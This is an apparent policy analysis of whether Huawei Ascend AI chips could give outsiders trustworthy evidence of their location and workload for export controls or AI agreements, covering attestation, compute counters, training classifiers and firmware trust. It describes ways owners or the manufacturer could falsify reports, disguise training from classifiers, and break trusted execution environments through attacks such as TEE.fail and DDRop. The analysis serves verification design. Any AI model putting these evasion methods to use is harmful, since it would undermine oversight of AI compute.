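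The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

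*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary in favour of the Act, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. This suggests that a chip already on the market can take part in such a test, but it does not show that an Ascend chip could reply as quickly or protect its key as well. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduces a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, which assesses location checks as a way to enforce export controls. Tavenner also cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

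### What Huawei would have to add

As far as Huawei's public documents show, its hardware cannot report its location in a way an outsider could trust. The Ascend 950 probably has the most important part, a key that identifies the NPU. It would also need a function that accepts an outsider's random number and quickly returns a reply that only that NPU could produce. Huawei or an independent laboratory would have to establish the shortest reply time for each chip model and firmware version. The attestation evidence should identify the firmware version, so the inspector knows which reply time to subtract from the measured delay.

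Reporting location does not clearly require new circuits. Huawei would first have to add attestation to the 910B and 910C, presumably through signed firmware, and someone would have to register the chips' public keys.

The inspectorate would need trusted servers as well. A server 1,000 km away can't show whether a chip is in the right building, or even the right city. For a declared data centre, putting a small trusted server on the site would be simpler. A round trip of 0.1 ms, after subtracting the reply time, would place the NPU within 10 km of that server if the signal travelled through fibre, or within 15 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The owner might try to move the server together with the chips, so the inspectorate would have to seal it in place and check its position from outside, perhaps with delay measurements from other servers.

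Huawei would have to sign the new firmware and may be reluctant, given Chinese objections to location functions in foreign chips. Without that firmware, an inspector could still use the Ascend 950's attestation functions during a visit by connecting directly to each card and checking its key against the register. The inspector would then know the location of each card that replied, at least on the day of the visit.

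## Reporting workload

Knowing where a chip is does not tell an inspector what it computes. The same Ascend cards could be training a new model, answering a bank's customers or forecasting the weather. A report on the computation could include any of four claims, which get harder to support from top to bottom:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Software loaded | The NPU is running an approved version of its software |
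| Amount of computing | The NPU did 6 × 10²⁰ operations in the past 18 days |
| Kind of computing | It spent those days training a model |
| Model | The model is the one that the company released in May |

Software hashing is routine, and measuring the amount of computing requires little more than a counter. Distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model) requires some judgement about what the operations were for. Identifying the model requires evidence that links activity across thousands of chips over several weeks.

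### Which software was loaded

Huawei's "NPU application measurement" function keeps measuring the NPU's key files, access-control policies and running status after start-up. Together with remote attestation, it should reveal unauthorised changes to important NPU software.

Huawei does not list the key files, but they are probably parts of its own software stack, because the stated aim is to protect that stack's integrity. "Running status" is also vague. It more likely means whether the software is still in its expected state, since the passage is about tampering, but it could include how busy the NPU is.

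Even if the key files included the customer's AI framework, the hash would reveal little about the job. A company could use the same copy of PyTorch, a widely used general-purpose framework, to train a model with 70 billion parameters one day and run a chatbot the next, and the hash would be identical. A hash of vLLM, a program for serving language models, would be a little more informative, but vLLM could sit idle while another program trained a model.

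The training script is closer to the job itself, but it may read the model's size from a settings file, so the same script could train a model with 1 billion parameters or 70 billion. An inspector would need hashes of the script, the settings and everything else the script loads, as well as readable copies to check against the hashes. Much of this software runs on the host, where a confidential virtual machine (cVM) could supply the hashes. Together, the files would give the inspector a fairly complete description of the program, but developers often treat them as trade secrets.

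### How much computing was done

Host software can find out a great deal about an Ascend chip's activity. The DSMI code that Huawei (2025) published defines queries for:

- the utilisation of AI cores, vector cores and AI CPUs, in some cases core by core
- the amount of high-bandwidth memory in use and the share of its bandwidth
- power draw to the nearest 0.1 watts, temperature and clock frequencies
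- traffic sent and received on the links between chips
- the processes using the NPU and the memory each one occupies

Huawei lists the basic utilisation query as supported on every main generation from the Ascend 310 to the 950. DCMI has similar queries for the 950 and can also report network packets and current UnifiedBus bandwidth on the Atlas 350 card.

Many of these values describe a single moment. An inspector's program may read a utilisation of 95% at noon from a chip that is idle a minute later. A running total would be more useful, and the closest thing to one in the DSMI code is a record with two timestamps and four event counts, apparently from a circuit that measures computing power. Huawei's code does not define the events, but if one were a completed matrix operation, the record would show how many the chip did between the two times.

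Frequent utilisation readings can at least give an upper limit. If *P* is the largest number of operations the chip can do per second, *u* its average utilisation and *t* the time in seconds, the number of operations *C* satisfies

*C* ≤ *u* × *P* × *t*

The limit may be loose, because a core can be busy without doing much useful arithmetic, for example while it waits for data. If a chip with a peak of 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second runs at 90% utilisation but does only 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the formula overstates its useful work by 80%.

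Huawei's *Function*, a reference page for programmers, describes a query that returns the usage of the matrix units, vector units and AI CPUs. Huawei warns that the result is meaningless while the profiler, a performance analysis tool, is on. The query also doesn't work on virtual NPUs and can't report memory utilisation.

These records, like the die ID, are unsigned and pass through the owner's driver, which is a more serious problem for an inspector. The Ascend 950's attestation evidence might include a usage counter, but nothing in Huawei's published interfaces indicates that it does. Huawei's (2026) cluster-management code also declares queries for utilisation, power and memory. These are probably meant for scheduling and maintenance, which don't require signatures.

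The NPU's firmware would have to read the counters itself, since a signature on numbers from the host would not make them true. If *a* is the NPU's private key, *n* the inspector's random number, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ the start and end of the period, the firmware could produce

*s* = Sign(*a*, *n* ‖ *C* ‖ *t*₁ ‖ *t*₂)

The total would have to survive a restart, and the NPU would need a clock that the owner can't set. Huawei's interfaces can query the NPU's system time but do not specify whether the owner can change that time.

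### One run on 10,000 chips

A rule about AI training would probably apply to a whole training run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

Consider a smaller run, in which a model with *N* = 70 billion parameters learns from *D* = 15 trillion tokens. In the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. That is 2*N* operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, or 4*N*. The whole run therefore takes about

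*C* = 6 × *N* × *D* = 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes about 182,000 chip-days, or 18 days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days on 100,000 of these chips.

Each of the 10,000 chips does 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations over the 18 days. A chip working alone could do the same number by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens. It could also do so by running a trained model with 8 billion parameters on 39 billion tokens, since inference needs only the forward pass. The signed counter would show the same correct total in all three cases.

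Adding up the counters doesn't show whether a site did one large run, because 10,000 small jobs would also total 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. But the sum does limit how large a run could have been. If all the chips at a site together did 10²⁴ operations in a month, nobody completed the whole run there in that month. For a site that should be doing very little computing, this might be all the inspector needs to know.

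To tell one large run from many small jobs, the inspector has to find out which chips worked together. A single Ascend 910A could not do this run. According to Dhar and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 147 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, while a 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory. Just loading the model would take at least five chips, and training needs more memory than that. The chips in a large run also must keep exchanging results, and signed reports could record evidence of those exchanges.

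The chips' reports would all need to cover the same period. Each would need to state how much data the chip exchanged with every other chip, and identify those chips by their keys. If chip 17 sent 40 terabytes to chip 18, chip 18's report should show 40 terabytes received from chip 17. If chip 18 sent no report, the inspector would still know to ask about it. DSMI's traffic counters measure traffic on each channel of a link but don't identify the chip at the other end, so the inspector would also need a reliable map of the cluster's wiring.

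*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring activity at network switches as well as at the chips. It lists the number of accelerators, steady high throughput and particular communication patterns as signs of a large training run. The chips' owner also owns the switches, so the switch records would need their own signatures.

Developers could also move a run partway through, since they routinely save a model's weights during training and could continue from them on other chips. If one site did the first nine days of the example run and another site did the rest, each would report about 3.15 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspector could connect the two halves if the last reports from the first site and the first reports from the second contained the same hash of the saved weights.

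Processing the reports would be easy. Hourly reports from 10,000 chips add up to about 4.3 million over 18 days, or about three per second. Getting every chip to report, and to identify its partners truthfully, would be much harder.

### Training or inference

In training, but not in inference, the chip runs a backward pass after a prediction and then updates the weights. In principle, the list of operators should therefore show which kind of work is under way.

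The GuardAIn prototype already checks this list through task attestation, but only for the customers who take part in the computation. Even if an inspector could read the list, it would not always show whether the workload was training or inference, because the forward and backward passes both consist largely of matrix multiplications. The step that updates the weights is more distinctive.

There may also be no complete list of tasks to approve in advance, because AI software can send an NPU a model's tasks one at a time as each becomes ready (eager mode) instead of all at once (graph mode). In eager mode, firmware would have to record the tasks as they ran. According to Dhar and colleagues, the 910A's task scheduler moves each finished task to a completion queue, which seems a convenient place for firmware to count the tasks by operator.

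Huawei's profiler already collects much of this information. It links the operators in a customer's program to the computing and communication operators that the NPU runs, according to MindStudio's *Profile Data File Reference*. One of the mappings is called "fwdbwd", presumably for forward and backward, and would be a strong sign of training. However, developers control whether the profiler runs and what happens to its output.

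An inspector might be able to recognise training without seeing the operators. Rahman and Tajdari read nine ordinary Nvidia counters once a second, without noticeably slowing the work. The counters covered utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and PCIe traffic, and none contained the model's weights or data. Using these readings from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, the researchers built a classifier that distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

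Huawei's interfaces have a close counterpart to each of the nine counters, so somebody could repeat the experiment on Ascend chips. The Nvidia classifier might not work on them. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. Those trained on eight GPU models were at least 99.8% accurate on the ninth, but all nine were Nvidia designs, so an Ascend classifier would need recordings from Ascend chips.

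The classifier mistook other work for training in about 3% of the 30-second periods. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment in a data centre with 10,000 chips all running inference. An inspector could wait to see whether the alarms persisted, but false alarms would persist too if a particular kind of inference looked like training. The classifier is therefore better suited to choosing which sites to visit than to proving a violation.

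Rahman and Tajdari also tested disguised training. The classifier was less accurate on disguises it had not been trained on, and much less accurate on some that exploited knowledge of how it worked. Training spread across several GPUs was harder to hide, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips. But the largest machines tested had only eight GPUs, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a cluster.

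The researchers assume that the hardware's owner can't falsify the counters. They therefore require a protected way to read the counters, signatures from a key in the hardware, and secure boot for the monitoring software. Secure boot could protect a monitor inside the Ascend firmware, and the Ascend 950 probably has a suitable key, but no Huawei publication describes a protected way to read the counters.

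Huawei may have experience relevant to recognising undeclared training. Its white paper mentions "hardware-based computing threat awareness", which detects cryptocurrency mining and ransomware. Huawei does not explain the method, but recognising unwanted mining is a similar problem.

Sensors outside the chip could monitor its workload without new firmware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses separate hardware to measure the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 NVL. The recordings include training, inference, non-AI work, and training hidden within declared inference. The method does not rely on the owner's driver or the chip's own counters, so it might suit the 910B and 910C, which have no documented attestation function. An inspectorate would have to fit and seal the sensors and learn the current pattern that each workload produces on an Ascend chip.

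### Which model

A hash of the weights is the most direct way to identify a model. If an NPU signed a hash of the weights in its memory, an inspector could confirm that the NPU had loaded a declared model. But a single training step changes the hash, as does rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8, so the inspector could not use it to recognise a slightly altered copy of a banned model.

The pattern of chip activity can also help to check a declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes comparing a chip's activity with the signature expected from the declared workload. This might work well for inference, because a large share of AI chips will probably run a fairly small number of popular models. It is not yet known how much the signatures vary, for example whether Llama 3 70B would look much the same on 16 Nvidia H100 chips as on 128.

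Such signatures should depend very little on the data. A model's activity looks much the same whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore study a model's code and activity while it handled harmless data, then check that the activity looked the same during secret work. For the same reason, they could hardly use activity to distinguish two models of identical design trained on different data, even if only one was dangerous.

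For training, the inspector needs evidence of how the weights were produced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions "training transcripts", a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which involves saving snapshots of the weights during a run. In the example run, hourly snapshots would produce about 437 files of 140 gigabytes each, or some 61 terabytes. A company with 10,000 AI chips could manage to store that much. The NPUs would only have to sign the hashes of the snapshots.

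An inspector could then pick one hour at random, repeat the training from one snapshot to the next and compare the results. This would take about 0.2% of the original run's computing. The inspector would also need the code, the training data for that hour and the temporary values that the training software keeps alongside the weights. Small rounding differences between runs would make an exact match unlikely, so the inspector would have to allow some tolerance. Signed hashes would stop the developer from inventing a different training history afterwards, but the inspector would still need access to material that the developer normally keeps secret.

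### A summary without the data

The NPU could support both confidential computing and inspection by signing a short summary of its workload. Firmware inside the protected area can read the counters without giving the host access to them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* similarly says that confidential computing can let customers prove chosen facts about their workloads to a regulator. For the example run, each chip could report its total operations, whether it was training, how much data it exchanged with each partner, and the hashes of the weights at the start and end.

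Even a summary can reveal how much data a developer used. A competitor who knew that the model had 70 billion parameters and that the training run took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations could divide the operations by six times the parameter count and learn that the developer used 15 trillion tokens. The reports could instead give ranges, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations for the whole run, if a trusted service first added up the chips' totals. Second-by-second power readings might reveal even more, so the classifier could run inside the NPU and output only its result, though nobody has shown this on an Ascend chip.

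Judging by Huawei's published material, no Ascend generation can yet give an outsider trustworthy evidence of its workload, except perhaps a signed hash of the 950's software. The most realistic next step is a signed total of operations. The chips already count many kinds of activity, and the total would be useful as a ceiling even before anyone could link the chips in a cluster. The Nvidia experiments suggest that a chip with secure counters could also report fairly reliably whether it was training a model. An inspector would still need the company's records to establish which model it trained, and could check those records against the chips' signatures.

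## Whether an outsider could rely on the reports

Suppose Huawei adds a signed count of operations to the Ascend 950, and an inspector receives a report that one chip did 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations last month. The signature is valid. To draw any conclusion about the owner, the inspector still has to accept five premises:

1. Only the chip can use its signing key.
2. Only approved firmware can reach that key.
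3. The approved firmware reports truthfully.
4. The verifier has the right certificates and reference values.
5. Somebody notices the chips that don't report.

Three parties might want to deceive the inspector. The chip's owner has the hardware in its own building, so it could attack the key or hide some chips. Huawei signs the firmware and issues the certificates, so it could produce a false report without attacking anything. The Chinese state could order Huawei or the owner to cheat, and may own some of the chips. A safeguard that works against an owner can be useless against Huawei, because Huawei could undermine the first four premises at once.

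### Keeping the key inside the chip

Other manufacturers' experience is discouraging. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, a physical attack that defeats the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap and says it takes about three minutes. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another physical attack on Intel and AMD servers, which requires $159 in parts and only one visit to the server. On Intel's system, the researchers also made an altered virtual machine pass attestation as a genuine one.

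Two attacks on AMD processors worked through software alone. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor could forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the extraction of a root secret from a server chip. For a register of chips, extraction would be worse than forgery, because Huawei could not replace the root secret of an Ascend chip that uses DICE, and an attacker who had it could calculate the chip's new keys after every firmware update.

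AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for the TEE.fail attack, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential virtual machines, explains that customers distrust the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trust it not to attack the hardware it hosts. Schneier objects that physical access is the very threat these systems should withstand. A cloud customer might reasonably accept AMD's position, since a large provider would risk its business by tampering with servers, but an inspector can't, because the company with physical access is the one under inspection.

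All of these attacks were on other makers' systems. Huawei says its roots of trust withstand physical attacks such as chip tampering, but that claim concerns the part of the chip that guards the keys. For the NPU's working memory, Huawei (2025) describes isolation from the host and does not mention encryption. Kunpeng servers offer optional memory encryption, but this may not be enough, since the Intel and AMD systems that were attacked also encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces two of the 2025 attacks to a weakness in the encryption itself that only new hardware can fix. Huawei's description of its encryption is too brief to show whether it has the same weakness.

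Huawei could reasonably reply that what an attacker can steal depends on where the key is stored. On Intel's systems the signing key is in main memory, as Sakurai points out, so an attack on that memory exposes it. A Kunpeng processor keeps its main attestation key in hardware, although the second key, which signs statements about a confidential virtual machine (cVM), may well be in main memory. On the Ascend 910A the root key is in eFuses, and the working memory is in the same package as the processor. A cheap device attached to the server probably couldn't reach either the root key or the working memory. But nobody seems to have published a determined attempt to attack an Ascend chip, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the chip is secure.

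Physical attacks are also slow to repeat. To falsify the reports of 5,000 chips, an owner might have to work on 5,000 cards, whereas they could run a software attack on every chip without opening a cabinet. Inspectors could seal the servers and look for damage from physical attacks.

Even if all keys are safe, an inspector could connect to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised server. They tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products named in the article come from Meta and Edgeless Systems. Diverting the connection can't alter a signed count of operations, but it could expose a secret sent over it. Huawei's procedure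 for cVMs ends with the user sending a disk key over an attested connection, so an inspectorate should have that step examined before using it.

### What Huawei's signature is worth

Secure boot prevents the owner's firmware from accessing the key, unless the owner can exploit a flaw or reinstall an old version. It doesn't restrict Huawei's firmware, so Huawei could sign a release that halves every count. Huawei could also certify a key that isn't in any chip. It might also have copies of the chips' secrets, which would let it sign any report without the chip. Sakurai writes that in TEEs generally, the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it.

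Huawei would lose customers if anyone caught it doing this, but it may not have a choice, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. Huawei has long denied that the law could force it to plant backdoors, and a foreign government has no good way to find out whether that is true. It would be prudent to design the checks on the assumption that Huawei is acting under state orders.

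Published code helps an outsider only a little in judging whether the reports are reliable. Anyone can read parts of the driver and openEuler's *Global Trust Authority*, the service that checks Ascend evidence. An outsider can therefore see how the evidence is checked, but the NPU firmware that produces it is unpublished. If that firmware produced a false report with a valid signature, even a flawless verifier would accept it.

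A laboratory outside China has already examined Huawei code that signs evidence, although the code was for network equipment. The HSM management firmware that passed a Dutch evaluation in 2023 includes a remote attestation service, which measures the device at start-up and while it runs, then signs the results, according to Huawei's security target. The evaluation covered the firmware's design, development and delivery. Huawei left later stages, including the setting of each device's keys and certificates, to a separate certification of the finished product, so the firmware evaluators would not have noticed if someone at the factory had kept a copy of the keys.

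Reproducible builds would address the firmware more directly. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same file. If *S* is the source code, *B* the build process and *h* the firmware hash in the chip's evidence, reviewers can check whether

*H*(*B*(*S*)) = *h*

If so, the chip started the code the reviewers read, no matter who signed it. This assumes that the earlier code computed *h* correctly, so they would have to check every earlier stage in the same way. For the boot ROM, they would have to compare the code with the silicon.

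Huawei could let reviewers read and build the source code in a closed room without publishing it. It currently delivers the HSM firmware and the cVM monitor as encrypted files. Britain's experience suggests that a review would be slow. From 2010 a centre in Banbury examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment for the British authorities. In 2018 its oversight board reported that it could not fully trace the software in British networks back to the code the centre had reviewed.

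Even honest reviewers with a perfect build could miss a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that attestation proves which code was loaded, "not that the code is correct". For attestation on the Kunpeng 950, Huawei claims only that the measurement report verifies the security of the initial system status.

If a chip ran only firmware signed by both Huawei and an inspectorate, neither could install a release alone. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, discusses a related idea in which a third party shares the root of trust, so that companies don't depend entirely on a chip maker. The drawbacks are that the inspectorate could delay an urgent security fix and that China would have to accept a foreign key in its data centres.

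Adding a second certificate for the chip's identity would be easier. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a machine signs the processor's unique ID, and the verifier requires this certificate as well as the manufacturer's. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. Sakurai had to emulate Arm CCA because no production hardware was available.

An inspectorate could use this method to endorse each chip it had seen, and could withdraw an endorsement without waiting for Huawei. It would be better to sign the chip's public identity key than its ID, because Huawei could certify a second key under the same ID. Sakurai chose the ID because attestation keys change with updates, but a DICE identity key survives ordinary firmware updates. Endorsing the key would prevent Huawei from adding chips that don't exist to the register, but Huawei could still install firmware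 that makes false reports on real chips.

Joint inspection could test for dishonest firmware without anyone reading source code. Chinese and foreign inspectors could pick chips at random, run a job of known size on each and compare the signed count with their own measurement. If a share *f* of the chips reports falsely and the inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

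1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of chips reported falsely, a test of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The firmware might be designed to detect tests and give correct reports during them, so inspectors should also measure some of the owner's ordinary jobs. None of these tests would reveal whether a chip's secret had been copied. To rule that out, inspectors would have to watch the factory process or have each chip generate a new key in their presence.

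Reproducible builds and random tests together would make it hard for Huawei to cheat through the firmware. Huawei's public documents describe neither for Ascend chips.

### Obtaining certificates and reference values

A foreign verifier can get some of the necessary files today. The root certificate for Huawei Cloud's QingTian Enclaves is online, but Huawei does not seem to have published one for the Ascend 950. Even if the chip returns its own certificate, a verifier needs to get the root certificate from someone other than the chip's owner.

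The Kunpeng processors are somewhere in between. The virtCCA verifier depends on a remote attestation server for these files. Huawei does not say in its overview who operates that server or whether non-customers may use it.

A foreign company that owned a suitable Kunpeng server could presumably pass on the expected hashes from the BIOS package. An inspector who got the hashes from the owner being inspected would have to check that they were Huawei's current values, because the owner could supply the hashes of an old release with a known flaw.

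This premise would be the easiest to fix. Huawei could publish its root certificates and a list of hashes with every release, and the files would be tiny. Confirming that Huawei has issued no certificates for keys outside any chip would be harder. It would help if Huawei kept a public list of certificates that it could add to but never delete from, and verifiers rejected any certificate not on it. Outsiders could then compare the list with shipments. For example, if Huawei had shipped 572,000 chips with one key each and the list had 600,000 certificates, 28,000 certificates would be unaccounted for.

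### Chips that stay silent

Most Ascend chips in use today may be unable to produce attestation reports, because Huawei documents no attestation function for generations before the 950. Newer machines can also fail to produce reports if the buyer ordered a Kunpeng server without the TEE or the administrator never turned it on. These are innocent reasons for a missing report, but an owner with something to hide could also give them.

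A register of Ascend chips would also miss other makers' hardware, so a company could report every Ascend chip faithfully and still train its model on Nvidia chips.

One remedy is to assume that every known chip without a valid report ran at full speed. At 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, such a chip would be counted as having performed 2.1 × 10²¹ operations in a 30-day month. An owner whose chips had performed far fewer would then benefit from reporting. The rule would also cover the 910B and 910C.

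The rule works only for chips that the inspector knows about. Delivery records come from Huawei, so the fifth premise also partly depends on Huawei's honesty. Outsiders can check the totals against market research and estimates of chip production, but a few hundred missing chips would fall within the margin of error. A large hidden cluster would be easier to find because of its power use. If each chip needs about a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, 10,000 chips need about 10 megawatts.

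### China's questions about the H20

China has already faced this problem as the outsider. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (Export Compliance Daily, *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025).

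According to the official account carried by China Daily (2025), the regulator gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August the authorities urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

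These reports mention no test showing a hidden function in the H20. The timing also suits a trade dispute, because Washington had allowed sales to resume only two weeks earlier. But the worry was reasonable, because a chip that reports its position to a foreign company could give that company's government a map of China's data centres, and members of Congress were openly asking for location checks. According to Newsroom America, the Chip Security Act as drafted would also accept facility inspections or company statements, but a Chinese buyer could hardly count on the mildest option being the one used. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing was still objecting a year later, when senators moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill.

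Huawei's customers in China could raise many of the same objections. A Chinese AI company might not want Huawei to know how many chips it has, where they are and how busy they are, because Huawei also runs a cloud business and develops its own models. A leaked signing key would endanger every customer. And if the chips ran only while their owner kept reporting, they would in effect have a remote off switch.

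Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that built-in remote controls create a single point of failure for hackers to exploit. It cites the US government's Clipper Chip of the 1990s, which gave the authorities access to encrypted communications and had fundamental flaws. Nvidia does accept optional software that the user controls.

Attestation on the Ascend 950 differs from a backdoor because the chip returns evidence when host software asks for it, and the owner decides whether to pass it on. Huawei could keep this arrangement, publish a description of every field in the evidence, and include no command to disable the chip. An owner who refused to report would then face a penalty or an inspection, but the chips would keep running. This would address the fear of a kill switch. Whether the reports revealed trade secrets would still depend on what they contained and who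 received them.

### Three possible users

How many of the premises hold depends on who is asking:

| Premise | Chinese regulator | Foreign government with an agreement | Foreign government without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the chip can use its key | Probably, against most owners | Only if Huawei has no copy and inspectors can check for tampering | Unknown |
| 2. Only approved firmware reaches the key | Yes, if Huawei obeys the regulator and prevents rollbacks | Only with a say over releases | No |
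| 3. The firmware reports truthfully | Yes, after a proper review | Only with joint review and tests | Unknown |
| 4. The verifier has the right files | Yes, on request | Yes, if the agreement requires it | In part |
| 5. Somebody notices silent chips | Mostly, for chips with delivery records | Mostly, with those records and site visits | No |

A Chinese regulator is by far the best placed to rely on the reports. It could order Huawei to hand over source code, certificates and delivery records, and it could send inspectors to any company's site. It would mainly have to guard against owners who tamper with chips or hide them. It might want to use the reports to find resold chips or to check how companies use subsidised computing. Huawei's white paper cites the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for work on traceable management of AI services, so officials probably have some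 interest in such records.

A foreign government with an agreement must consider that the Chinese state, Huawei and the owner might cooperate against it. It would need terms on firmware review, random tests and visits before it could rely much on the reports. But if inspectors found 2,000 chips running that had been reported idle, signed reports, unlike a written declaration, would show which chips had sent false reports, and China could not easily dismiss these as clerical errors. China would presumably ask for the same access to Nvidia's chips in return, and the H20 dispute suggests that it would have many questions about them.

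Without an agreement, a foreign government can't make anyone in China reply. It could rent an Ascend server through a cloud company and study the format of the evidence from that machine, but it would learn nothing about the machines it couldn't rent.

The prospects are better for Ascend chips in a third country. A data centre there might want to show a foreign government that it still has all 500 of its chips. The operator would have a reason to answer every challenge, just as a cloud company has a reason to answer its customers' challenges. The foreign government would still depend on Huawei for the certificates, but it could compare the replies with import records and visit the site if the operator agreed.
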